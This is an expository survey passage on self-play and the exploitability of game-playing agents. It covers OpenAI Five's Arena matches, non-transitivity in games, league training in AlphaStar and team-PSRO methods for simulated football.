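On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against OG, the reigning world champions, and won the first two games in 38 and 21 minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unusual line-up, chosen to exploit what it saw as OpenAI Five's weaknesses. After OG's first pick, OpenAI's drafting program raised its estimate of OpenAI Five's chances from 52.8% to 65.1%.

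Two games are weak evidence, because a team as good as OG would win both a quarter of the time. Irpan (2019) also pointed out that one ranking site had OG in only 11th place at the time. OpenAI Five's longer record is more convincing. From October 2018 on, it won all twelve of its listed games against four professional teams, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if the teams were equally good. But it kept training between those matches, so the record covers a series of improving strategies and not a fixed one.

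### Four days against the public

OpenAI knew that clever players could exploit its earlier one-against-one bot, and it wanted to know whether they could also exploit its five-player team. Its own ratings could not test this because they came from games against 83 reference agents, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five, so a weakness that all the versions shared would not have shown up. From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the team in what it called the Arena.

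OpenAI Five played competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42. The wins include 3,140 games that humans abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

Sources disagree on whether the bots' strategy was fixed during the Arena. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning, whereas Packt Hub writes that they kept learning. The training run ended on April 22, the day after the Arena closed, so the accounts are hard to reconcile. The disagreement makes little difference here because, at 250 years of self-play per day, four more days would have added about 2% to the team's experience. The Arena's competitive games would have added even less, since they total less than a year of play even at 45 minutes each.

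Humans needed 459 games to get their first win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, while Player.One (2019) counts 22. The lower figure fits better with the winning streaks that Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) describes. One team won ten games and three others won three in a row, which leaves 23 wins for everyone else. The higher figure is possible if OpenAI counted changed line-ups as separate teams.

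### One team's repeatable method

The team with ten wins won them in a row, using the same plan each time. According to ONE Esports, the players spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map and avoided group fights. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these could reach the base, because buildings in Dota take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape ambushes and attack buildings. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, since OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient once it was exposed.

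Avoiding group fights had also worked against the 2018 versions, so some of the weakness may have survived eight months of further self-play. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the hand-written parts of the system were a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but the team could still learn to handle invisibility.

Luck cannot explain ten wins in a row. Even a team with a 74% chance of winning each game would manage it only about 5% of the time. Because this was the best streak among thousands of teams, the team's true chance may have been somewhat lower than 74%, but it was surely far above the average team's 1%. OpenAI Five probably lost most of the time against this one plan.

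Practice seems to have mattered too. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, these teams played about 175 games in total, or six to eight each, while the average team in the Arena played 2.3. Some of the difference arises because teams that play more games have more chances to win one, and because good players are less likely to give up.

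### What a 99.4% win rate is evidence of

The Arena results clearly refute the broadest reading of "no fixed strategy can guarantee a consistent victory", because a team whose strategy was fixed, or very nearly so, won consistently against thousands of opponents, including some professionals. As with the poker program Pluribus, this does not contradict the limit on what a fixed strategy can guarantee, which concerns only the worst possible opponent.

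The Arena is a much weaker test of whether an opponent could learn to beat the team. Players had four days and spent an average of two and a half hours each, according to GamesBeat. They shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord, and Brockman argued that the whole internet had failed to find the kind of easy trick that beats hand-written bots. That is a fair point about easy tricks, but the hide-and-seek seekers needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box riding, and human players cannot search on that scale. Researchers later ran automated searches against Go programs, but nobody did so against OpenAI Five in the Arena.

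OpenAI Five also had advantages that don't depend on strategy. It received all the information visible to its team at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, against about 250 for a typical human responding to something they see. A team that executes this well can win with a predictable plan, as the StarCraft stalkers can by shooting and backing away.

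The strongest evidence that OpenAI Five could be beaten is a follow-up experiment by OpenAI. After the Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a new team, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game environment. Training took about two months and a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

If the teams swap sides equally often, Dota 2 is symmetric and its value is a 50% win rate. The final OpenAI Five won less than 2% of its games against Rerun, so its exploitability is at least 48 percentage points. The maximum is 50, yet OpenAI Five had just won 99.4% of its games against the public. Rerun learned by self-play and was not trained to counter OpenAI Five in particular, so a best response would do at least as well. The result is weaker evidence about predictability, because Rerun may have been better at everything.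 OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty changes to its network and its game, and the researchers think this long process left it stuck at a lower level.

### Later work on self-play

Rerun also showed that the final recipe could reproduce and then pass OpenAI Five's level without the detours of the original ten months. Berner and colleagues conjectured that the same approach would work for any zero-sum game between two teams, provided that computers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of the game at once. AlphaStar, which reached a high level at full StarCraft II in the same year, relied instead on a league of agents, some of which trained specifically to beat others.

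Later work has been more cautious about self-play. A survey by Zhang and colleagues lists OpenAI Five among the field's successes but warns that self-play may settle on suboptimal strategies and needs a great deal of computation. OpenAI Five's plateau illustrates both problems. The hide-and-seek teams and the Generals.io program kept progressing without older opponents, however, so such opponents are not always necessary.

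In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) treat hide-and-seek as an example of an artificial arms race. They argue that self-play searches for the most robust strategy, not for all the ways to beat a given opponent. Their method instead holds a set of strategies for one side fixed and searches for many different strong replies to each. It then selects some of those replies, holds them fixed, and searches for the first side's replies to them.

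The original version of the method kept replies that behaved differently from one another. Anne and colleagues instead had all the replies play a tournament against the previous opponents, and kept replies that differed in which opponents they struggled against. This produced stronger and more varied strategies in the three games they tried: Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase, and a chase with several pursuers and evaders. Applied to a team like OpenAI Five, such a search would look for several kinds of winning plan at once, whereas the Arena's players are known to have repeated only one. All three games are far simpler than Dota 2, though, and every step of the search requires playing many more matches.

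## How often strategies beat each other in cycles: nine games measured

OpenAI Five beat almost everyone and then lost almost every game to Rerun. That record suits a game decided mostly by skill, unlike rock-paper-scissors, where strategies only beat each other in a cycle. Most games that people play involve both skill and cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, a 2020 paper by a DeepMind group led by Wojciech Czarnecki, proposes that the two combine in the same way in most of these games, with cycles becoming rarer among the strongest strategies. If that is right, a fixed strategy near the top can beat nearly everything below it.

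### The shape of the top

An upright spinning top can represent the strategies in a game. A strategy's height on the top is its skill, and the top's width at each height shows how many strategies of about that skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

Czarnecki and colleagues give two reasons why games people enjoy should have this shape. Practice has to help, so stronger players must usually beat weaker ones. There must also be different styles, such as chess openings that do well against some openings and badly against others. Style matters less among the best players, which narrows the tip. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything, and those that do must lose on purpose.

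In the strict version of the hypothesis, strategies split into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From top to bottom, the layers grow until the widest and then shrink. Few games divide so neatly, so the study uses a looser method called Nash clustering. It computes the equilibrium of a table of results between strategies, and the strategies that the equilibrium plays with positive probability form the first cluster. The method then removes those strategies, computes a new equilibrium among the rest, and repeats until none remain. Where several equilibria exist, it uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly.

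Here is a small made-up example with five strategies. Each entry is the row strategy's win rate minus its loss rate, so 0.2 means it wins 60% of games if there are no draws.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| E | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

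A beats all the others, so the equilibrium always plays A, and A alone is the first cluster. With A removed, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. In a cycle of three, the equilibrium weight of each strategy is proportional to the margin between the other two. That gives B, C and D weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, or 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 after normalizing. Against B, for example, this mixture gains $0.6 \times 1/6 = 0.1$ from D and loses $0.2 \times 1/2 = 0.1$ from C. Against E it gains 0.4 on average, so the equilibrium never plays E. The second cluster is therefore B, C and D, and the third is E alone. The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 are narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a small spinning top.

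E beats D, which the strict version does not allow between layers, so it would put B, C, D and E in a single layer. Nash clusters guarantee only that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one when each side can choose freely among its members. Here the second cluster can choose C against E and gain 0.6.

Counting three-way cycles also measures non-transitivity, but the results do not always match the clusters. The table contains two such cycles, B-C-D and B-E-D, so E belongs to a cycle even though it is alone in its cluster.

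### Why long cycles must exist

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that any game with enough moves contains very large cycles. Their proof numbers the strategies. Each strategy signals its own number through its opening moves and decodes the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. It then looks up in a built-in table whether to win or lose against that opponent. Since the table can specify any set of results, it can specify a cycle through all the strategies.

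The length of the cycle depends on how much information the players can exchange while each can still win or lose. In tic-tac-toe they can exchange 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can encode a number in the order it fills 180 points on its own half of the board, and then whoever is supposed to lose can resign. This allows about 1,000 bits and a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, the lower bound is 36,000 bits.

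Nobody plays like this, so the proof does not show that a learning team would ever run into these cycles. It does show that training cannot rely on collecting opponents that happen to beat the current policy, because there are far too many ways to beat a policy without being better than it.

### Nine games and their profiles

The nine games were StarCraft II and eight small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3-by-3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ deterministic strategies that behave differently, so the researchers had to sample strategies.

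For each board game, the researchers built 2,000 players from standard search methods. Some looked up to nine moves ahead, and others ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games before each move. Fifty random seeds per setting made players of similar strength behave differently. To cover the weak end of the skill range, 900 of the players tried to lose. Every pair played two games, swapping who went first. Removing players with identical results left about 1,000 per game. For StarCraft, the researchers used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training league.

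In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends, as predicted. In 3-by-3 Go, however, even the strongest strategies formed clusters of more than one, so some variety of style mattered at the top.

Games invented for study gave different results. In Blotto, each player divides ten units among five fields and tries to hold more fields than the opponent. Its clusters kept growing with strength, because the best play chooses randomly among all the orderings of a good division. Kuhn poker showed a similar pattern. An artificial game in which a single rating determines each win rate had no cycles, but adding random noise to its results made the clusters grow substantially with strength. Errors in measured win rates can therefore look like cycles.

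### How many opponents a learner needs

The five-strategy table also shows why keeping a population of strategies helps. Suppose training keeps only the latest strategy and replaces it with the one that has the lowest average result among those that beat it. This is a pessimistic model of a learner that makes small improvements. Training that starts from E moves to B, then D, then back to E, and never reaches A.

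Now suppose it keeps two strategies and a newcomer must beat both. If it starts with E and D, the weakest newcomer that beats both is C, which replaces E. Only A beats both C and D, so A comes next.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that if the population contains a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher cluster. In the example, that would require storing B, C and D, but two strategies were enough, so storing the whole cluster is sufficient but not necessary.

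The researchers then simulated training on their sampled tables. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games. Larger ones improved for a while, then cycled among stronger strategies. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in the artificial game where a single rating describes each strategy's strength, and no population size helped in a purely cyclic game.

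Nobody can compute the critical population size for a game like Dota, because that would require searching the whole game. But the hypothesis predicts that a program needs fewer stored opponents if it starts out stronger, for instance by first imitating human players or by searching ahead. The simulation also chose from a ready-made list of strategies, whereas a real learner has to find the next one and may find one that beats the population but is weak against everything else.

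### Human chess and xiangqi records

Search programs with random seeds may not resemble the strategies people use. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* repeated the analysis on over one billion human games from two online chess sites, Lichess and FICS, using Nash clustering and counts of three-way cycles. The results again had the shape of a spinning top, with most cycles among players with middling ratings. Players also tended to have more trouble raising their ratings where cycles were more common. One explanation is that a player who fixes one weakness there keeps meeting opponents whose style exposes another, though ratings may stall for other reasons.

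In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). They grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. Most of the cycles involved groups that won between 40% and 60% of their games on average. Noise is a bigger concern here than with a billion chess games. Groups with neighbouring ratings win about half their games against each other, so a small error can reverse which group appears stronger. Where two groups had no recorded games against each other, the researchers filled in the result predicted by their ratings, which cannot create a cycle.

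Their example of a cycle among self-play programs has the same problem. It involves three programs, called black, red and blue here. Black beat red in 62% of games, red beat blue in 54%, and blue beat black in 63% (after correcting an apparent misprint). Each figure comes from at least 100 games. With 100 games the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so red may not be better than blue.

*Peer Pressure* (2026) addresses this problem in a contest between AI agents that attack and defend computer code. The researchers played saved versions of the two sides against each other, with 120 attempts per pairing. After they accounted for the general strength of each attacker and defender, the remaining differences varied six times as much as chance would produce, so some attackers were unusually effective against particular defenders. A raw count would not have shown this, because in 14 of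 15 pairs of versions each did better than the other against some opponent, but randomly shuffled results gave about the same number.

At the top of human chess, cycles do seem to be rare. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player had a rating of at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Their model gives each player a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$, and predicts

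$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If every $v$ is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite and there are no cycles. This was what the model found for chess once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games between them. Professional StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The model captures only the largest pattern in the results, so smaller cycles may remain in both games.

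Bertrand and colleagues also show that the ordinary Elo rating, which gives each player a single number, can rank players wrongly even without cycles. Suppose player 1 beats each of players 2 and 3 in 55% of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. Elo ranks player 2 above player 1 because player 2 wins so often against player 3, even though player 1 usually beats both.

### When one strong strategy is enough

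A simple model from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* makes the practical consequence precise. Let $S_i$ be the skill of strategy $i$, and let $W_{ij}$ be a random number for how well its style suits it against strategy $j$. The payoff is

$$f(i,j) = S_i - S_j + \tfrac12\,(W_{ij} - W_{ji}).$$

If every $W$ is at most $m$ in size, style can shift a result by at most $m$, so a strategy whose skill is more than $m$ ahead of its opponent's wins whatever their styles. Three strategies can form a cycle only if their skills all lie within $2m$ of each other.

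In games like this, fixed strategies fail to win consistently mainly against opponents of similar skill. OpenAI Five had a large lead in skill over most of the public, but not over Rerun. In the StarCraft arena, squads trained side by side with the same resources were often close in skill, so style could decide more of the battles.

The width of the tip depends on the kind of game. In all eight board games, players take turns and see everything, so a perfect player would not need to randomise and a narrow tip is expected. In poker or Blotto, the best play is a random mix of strategies, so even the strongest single strategy can be beaten. Squad battles and Dota also have hidden information and simultaneous moves, which makes them closer to poker in this respect.

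StarCraft II is the only one of the nine games with these features, but its sample is the least reliable. AlphaStar trained new agents to beat all earlier ones and never trained the early agents against the later ones, so the early agents look like strategies designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that their profile describes the AlphaStar league rather than StarCraft itself.

### What a sample leaves out

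Adding a sixth strategy, F, to the earlier table shows how much one missing opponent can matter. F beats A in 60% of games and loses every game against B, C, D and E. Although F has by far the worst record, it raises A's exploitability from 0 to 0.2. A still beats every strategy except F. The equilibrium now puts probability 5/7 on A and 1/7 each on B and F, so the first cluster grows from one strategy to three.

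Sampling search programs with random seeds is unlikely to produce an F, because F is useful only against A. Finding one usually requires training an opponent against A, and opponents trained this way have beaten even superhuman Go programs. A narrow tip in a sampled profile is therefore good evidence that a strong strategy beats ordinary opponents, but weak evidence that it has no serious weakness.

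Even a trained attacker may fail to find a program's weaknesses. Li, Xiong and colleagues trained their xiangqi program, JiangJun, against an equilibrium mixture of stored policies, and it won 99.41% of its games against people on the messaging app WeChat. To estimate its exploitability, they trained an attacker against it, which won 8.41% of games. The same kind of attacker won 25.53% against a program trained by ordinary self-play. But a copy of JiangJun would score 50% against the original, so unless most games were draws, the attacker was far from a best response, and its low win rate may reflect a weak attack.

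All of these profiles also treat each side as a single player, but a team would need shared randomness to play the mixture in a Nash cluster.

### Digital Red Queen: programs evolved against their predecessors

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is convenient for studying cycles because each strategy is a short piece of code. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same 8,000-cell memory, and each tries to make the others crash. Some scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes and revises the warriors.

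The search starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini modifies existing warriors, and a simulator tests each new version in battles against the champions of earlier rounds, with all of them in memory at once. A warrior earns points for surviving, and more points when fewer others survive. The search keeps the best warrior for each combination of two traits, the number of processes a warrior starts and the amount of memory it touches, to avoid settling on one idea too early. The winner of each round joins the list of champions and never changes again.

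Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Fixed programs were therefore easy to counter, though the counters were mostly specialists.

They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and measured generality, the share of 317 human-written warriors that a champion beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds, although the champions trained only against their own predecessors. One of the better warriors beat 80.13% of the human-written ones and tied another 4.41%. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, though their code stayed just as different. The trend is weak and shows up only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential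 number of rounds.

The rise in generality fits the upright axis of the spinning top, since training against a single lineage produced skills that worked against unfamiliar opponents. The evidence on cycles is harder to interpret. Increasing the number of earlier champions in each battle from one to ten cut three-way cycles by 77%. But a champion that beats all its predecessors cannot form a cycle with any two of them, so success at the training task automatically removes cycles. The remaining cycles show where training fell short, perhaps partly because champions trained in battles with several opponents but cycles were counted from one-on-one results. The drop is good evidence that stored opponents help training, as in the nine-game simulations, but it does not measure how cyclic Core War is.

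## Simulated football: training against a population of teams

In the Core War experiments, a program evolved to beat one fixed opponent usually did poorly against the rest. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a simulated team sport. The simulator runs eleven-a-side matches with offsides, corners and cards, each lasting 3,000 steps, or five minutes of play. By default, the learning policy controls one player at a time, and a simple rule-based program moves the teammates. Another rule-based program, the built-in team, plays the other side.

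Kurach and colleagues trained an agent, A, against the built-in team at medium difficulty. They then froze A and trained a new agent, B, against it. The table shows the results over five repetitions.

| Match | Average goal difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A against the built-in team | +4.25 | 1.72 |
| B against A | +11.93 | 2.19 |
| B against the built-in team | −0.27 | 0.33 |

B outscored A by a goal every 25 seconds but could not beat the built-in team. That team is not especially strong, since the best baseline algorithm in the same work beat it by 5.54 goals after 500 million training steps.

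This tests predictability directly, and A did very badly. Both sides have the same players and controls, so the match is symmetric and A's exploitability is at least 11.93 goals per match.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy only in situations that come up during training. B trained only against A, so A's habits determined which situations B practised. If A leaves one wing open, for example, B scores by running down that wing and gains nothing from learning to pass around a defender who covers it. The built-in team plays differently, and B had never practised against it. A had the same weakness, because the built-in team never exploited the gaps that B later found.

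It is less certain that the three teams form a cycle. The standard error of the −0.27 is about 0.15, so B may be slightly worse than the built-in team or about equal to it.

### Choosing the next opponent

The obvious remedy is to keep old opponents in training, and the main methods differ in how often each of them plays. Fictitious self-play, in the recent form that Zhang and colleagues describe, weights them equally:

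1. Store a copy of an untrained policy.
2. In round $i$, train the policy against the $i-1$ stored copies, drawing each with probability $1/(i-1)$.
3. Store a copy of the result and repeat from step 2.

The method takes little compute because it doesn't require measuring how the copies perform against each other. But the learner plays opponents it already beats easily as often as those that still beat it. One variant draws only from recent copies, such as the most recent half.

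Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses the weights by game theory. It is the double-oracle method with reinforcement learning in place of exact best responses:

1. Start with a population of one untrained policy.
2. Play every pair of stored policies against each other and enter the average results in a table.
3. Compute the equilibrium mixture of that table.
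4. Train a new policy from scratch, drawing its opponent for each match from the mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and repeat from step 2, until a new policy no longer gains anything against the mixture.

The football results can illustrate step 3 if we treat the averages as results between three particular teams.

| | Built-in team | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in team | 0 | −4.25 | +0.27 |
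| A | +4.25 | 0 | −11.93 |
| B | −0.27 | +11.93 | 0 |

The results form a cycle of three, so the weights follow from the margins as in the earlier five-strategy table. They are 11.93 for the built-in team, 0.27 for A and 4.25 for B, or 72.5%, 1.6% and 25.8%. Against this mixture, A gains $4.25 \times 0.725 = 3.08$ goals from the built-in team and loses $11.93 \times 0.258 = 3.08$ to B. The next learner would therefore play the built-in team in almost three quarters of its matches, whereas under fictitious self-play it would play each opponent in a third of them.

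The mixture is sensitive to small errors in the table. If B had beaten the built-in team by a tenth of a goal, it would have beaten both opponents, and the equilibrium would be B alone. The next learner would then train against a single opponent, as B did. Later rounds can correct this, because the population keeps the old teams and the equilibrium changes once a counter to B joins. Weighting all teams equally instead of using the equilibrium avoids this sensitivity and turns PSRO into a form of fictitious play.

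Many variants of PSRO reward variety in the population, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a population more varied by earlier measures is not necessarily closer to equilibrium.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar added opponents whose only job was to find weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, describe a league of four learners, all starting from a network that had imitated human games:

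- The main agent, which plays in the final evaluation, trains against the whole league.
- The main exploiter trains only against the main agent.
- Two league exploiters train against the whole league, looking for weaknesses that its members share.

All four regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league. An exploiter adds a copy when its win rate is high enough or its time runs out. It may then restart from the imitation network, which lets it look for a different weakness.

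The main agent chooses its opponents by prioritised sampling. If it beats a stored opponent with probability $x$, it draws that opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$. Suppose it beats three opponents in 90%, 70% and 40% of games. With $p = 1$ it meets them in 10%, 30% and 60% of its games, and with $p = 2$ in 2%, 20% and 78%. For a learner that still loses to almost every opponent, Zhang and colleagues describe a different weight, $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of similar strength.

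AlphaStar beat top professionals, but some strong human players later defeated it easily with unusual strategies, such as building cannons beside its base early in the game. Huang and colleagues suspected that the exploiters were the cause. They rebuilt the league, ran it for ten days, and found that the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The main agent won 70.2% of its games on average against all the stored opponents, but only 1% against the one that beat it most often.

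The paper's own version, ROA-Star, directs many of the exploiters toward particular openings. Some perfect an opening that already works well for the main agent, and others try openings that the main agent has rarely managed to play. ROA-Star's main agent won 84.1% of its games on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. In shorter runs of five days, the lowest win rate against the other versions' main agents was 6% with the original exploiters, 12% with exploiters that followed randomly chosen openings, and 21% with exploiters that followed deliberately chosen ones. The full ROA-Star, which also learns to predict the opponent's strategy, reached 50%.

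The 1% figure is weak evidence about the original AlphaStar, because the rebuilt league ran 2,400 games at once for each learner, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000, and used one map and one of the three playable races. The comparison between versions is fairer, since Huang and colleagues gave them all the same hardware.

The finished ROA-Star agent also played 20 matches against each of three professionals, who were encouraged to look for its weaknesses. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. The final scores were 12–8, 10–10 and 10–10. These are close to an even result, which is the most a fixed strategy can guarantee, but 20 matches are too few to show whether its win rate would have kept falling.

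### Why teams get stuck

AlphaStar controls its whole army as one player. In a team game, by contrast, every best response is a joint policy, and the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the size of the team. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, count the plans that assign a joint action to every combination of private observations. For $t$ teammates with $n_a$ actions and $n_o$ observations each, there are

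$$\left(n_a^{\,t}\right)^{\left(n_o^{\,t}\right)}.$$

Two teammates, each with two actions and two observations, have 256 such plans, and three teammates have almost 17 million. If each player acts only on its own observations, the totals drop to 16 and 64, but they still grow exponentially with the number of players.

Reinforcement learning improves the current policy in small steps rather than going through these plans one by one, and a team learning this way can get stuck. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows this in rock-paper-scissors for teams of two, in which each teammate chooses 0 or 1. Two 0s make rock, two 1s make scissors, and one of each makes paper (after correcting an apparent slip in the published rules). If both teams always play scissors, a player who switches alone turns the team's move into paper, which loses. If both teammates switched together,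 they would play rock and win. In simulations, self-play and fictitious self-play both settled on scissors and stayed there.

Here the learners settle at an equilibrium of separate players, whereas in two-against-two matching pennies they spiralled away from one. An opposing team that coordinates can beat them every time.

In another of Xu and colleagues' games, each of $N$ teammates again chooses 0 or 1. The team with more 1s normally wins by the difference, but a team of all 0s beats every other team. A player who switches from 1 to 0 lowers the team's score by a point unless all the teammates have already chosen 0. If ten players choose at random, the other nine all choose 0 only once in 512 games on average, so each player learns to choose 1. Xu and colleagues prove that, from a random start, a broad class of self-play algorithms fails to find the winning strategy with a probability that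 approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows.

They also prove that learning against a fixed opponent, either all 0s or all 1s, succeeds from every starting point where self-play succeeds and from some where self-play fails. Fixed opponents therefore make teamwork easier to learn, as well as providing variety.

### Training a whole team as a best response

In *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, McAleer, Farina and colleagues apply the PSRO loop to teams. Each entry in the population is a complete team, and in each round MAPPO trains a new team against the mixture of stored opponents. Before a match, team members use shared randomness to choose which stored team to play as. If training always found the best joint response, the loop would end at an equilibrium between coordinated teams.

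This guarantee does not cover speed. In some games, every joint strategy must enter the population before the loop ends, and no general convergence rate is known. Exact best responses also cannot be computed in large games. According to McAleer and colleagues, the best exact methods handle games with only a few tens of thousands of terminal sequences. In football, reinforcement learning approximates the best response instead, so the guarantee is a reason to try the method but does not ensure the result.

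McAleer and colleagues report that Team-PSRO beat self-play in Google Research Football, and that a mix-and-match version, which lets a member of one stored team play alongside a member of another, did better still. Ten stored teams of two provide 100 possible pairs without further training, although the table of results grows from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100. The researchers suggest that this is worthwhile when the population is small, because training a new team then takes more computation than playing test matches.

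Team-PSRO has a weakness when teammates share one policy, as they usually do under MAPPO. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, demonstrate it with different rules for team rock-paper-scissors. If the first teammate chooses b, the team plays scissors. If the first chooses a, the second decides between rock (a) and paper (b). Suppose both use the same policy, which chooses a with probability $x$. The team then plays paper with probability $x(1-x)$ and scissors with probability $1-x$. Against an opponent that always plays rock, its average payoff is

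$$x(1-x) - (1-x) = -(1-x)^2 .$$

This is never above zero, and it is zero only when the team also always plays rock. Team-PSRO therefore finds no improvement on rock and keeps playing it, while a team with separate policies would play paper and win every game. The problem disappears if the shared network also receives each player's identity, since it can then give different players different actions.

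The solution that Liu and colleagues propose, H-PSRO, gives each teammate a separate policy. Their earlier method, S-PSRO, also updates teammates one after another. The first member improves its policy against the frozen opponents and passes the result to the second, who takes it into account, and so on down the team. This works because the team's advantage, meaning how much better a joint action is than expected, splits into individual contributions:

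$$A(o, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(o, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}, a_m).$$

Here $o$ is what the team observes, and $A_m$ is what member $m$'s action adds, given the actions of the members before it. If every member chooses an action that adds a positive amount, the total is positive. The number of policies to train grows only in proportion to the size of the team.

A team that improves steadily can still stop short of a best response. In Xu and colleagues' game, a team that always plays scissors against scissors cannot improve step by step, because the first player to update makes the team lose. PSRO therefore normally trains each new team from scratch, since a team that still plays at random will sometimes play rock, which a team settled on scissors never does.

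Starting from scratch is expensive when every new team has to learn again how to pass a ball. Fictitious Cross-Play, Xu and colleagues' method, divides the work between a main team that never restarts and a series of counter-teams that do:

1. The main team plays itself in 20% of its matches. Otherwise it meets stored teams, and those that beat it most often appear most often.
2. Meanwhile, a counter-team starts from scratch, or from an early stage of training, and plays only against frozen copies of the main team. It mostly meets those that it beats about half the time.
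3. Copies of both teams join the population. The main team continues from where it was, and a new counter-team begins.

The counter-teams resemble AlphaStar's main exploiter, except that they train against past versions of the main team. In team rock-paper-scissors, Fictitious Cross-Play quickly reached the even mixture. PSRO circled it and approached slowly, and a version of PSRO that never restarted got stuck on scissors.

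### Eleven a side

Xu and colleagues used Fictitious Cross-Play to train a team for the full eleven-a-side match. It won over 94% of its matches against both the hard built-in team and TiKick, previously the strongest program to control all the players. TiKick had learned by imitating WeKick, which won a 2020 competition with over 1,000 entries. The new team had not trained against the built-in teams, but it did about as well against the medium and hard ones as policies that Kurach and colleagues had trained specifically to beat them. This comparison is rough because Kurach and colleagues' policies controlled one player at a time. B, trained against a single opponent, could not match the medium team.

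*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and the company 4Paradigm, learns to play the same match without demonstrations from humans or programs. One network controls the ten outfield players and receives each player's identity, while simple rules control the goalkeeper. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, the team works through ten levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, its players start near the opponent's goal and face weak opponents, so they soon score by accident and can learn from it. At each later level, they start further away and play a copy of themselves from the level below.

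The longer stage repeats two steps. In the first, the team plays its most recently stored version in 80% of matches and older versions in the rest, until it wins 80% of its games against the most recent one. In the second, it plays the whole population, with prioritised sampling at $p = 2$, until it wins 80% of those games on average. A copy of the team then joins the population and the cycle starts again.

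To help the players learn together, TiZero limits how much each update can change the probability of the team's joint action, whereas MAPPO limits the change for each player's action separately. Small individual changes can add up to a large joint change. If ten players each make their chosen action 2% more likely, the joint action becomes 22% more likely. In cooperative test games, TiZero's version matched or beat MAPPO, and in football it cut the graphics memory needed from 196 to 121 gigabytes.

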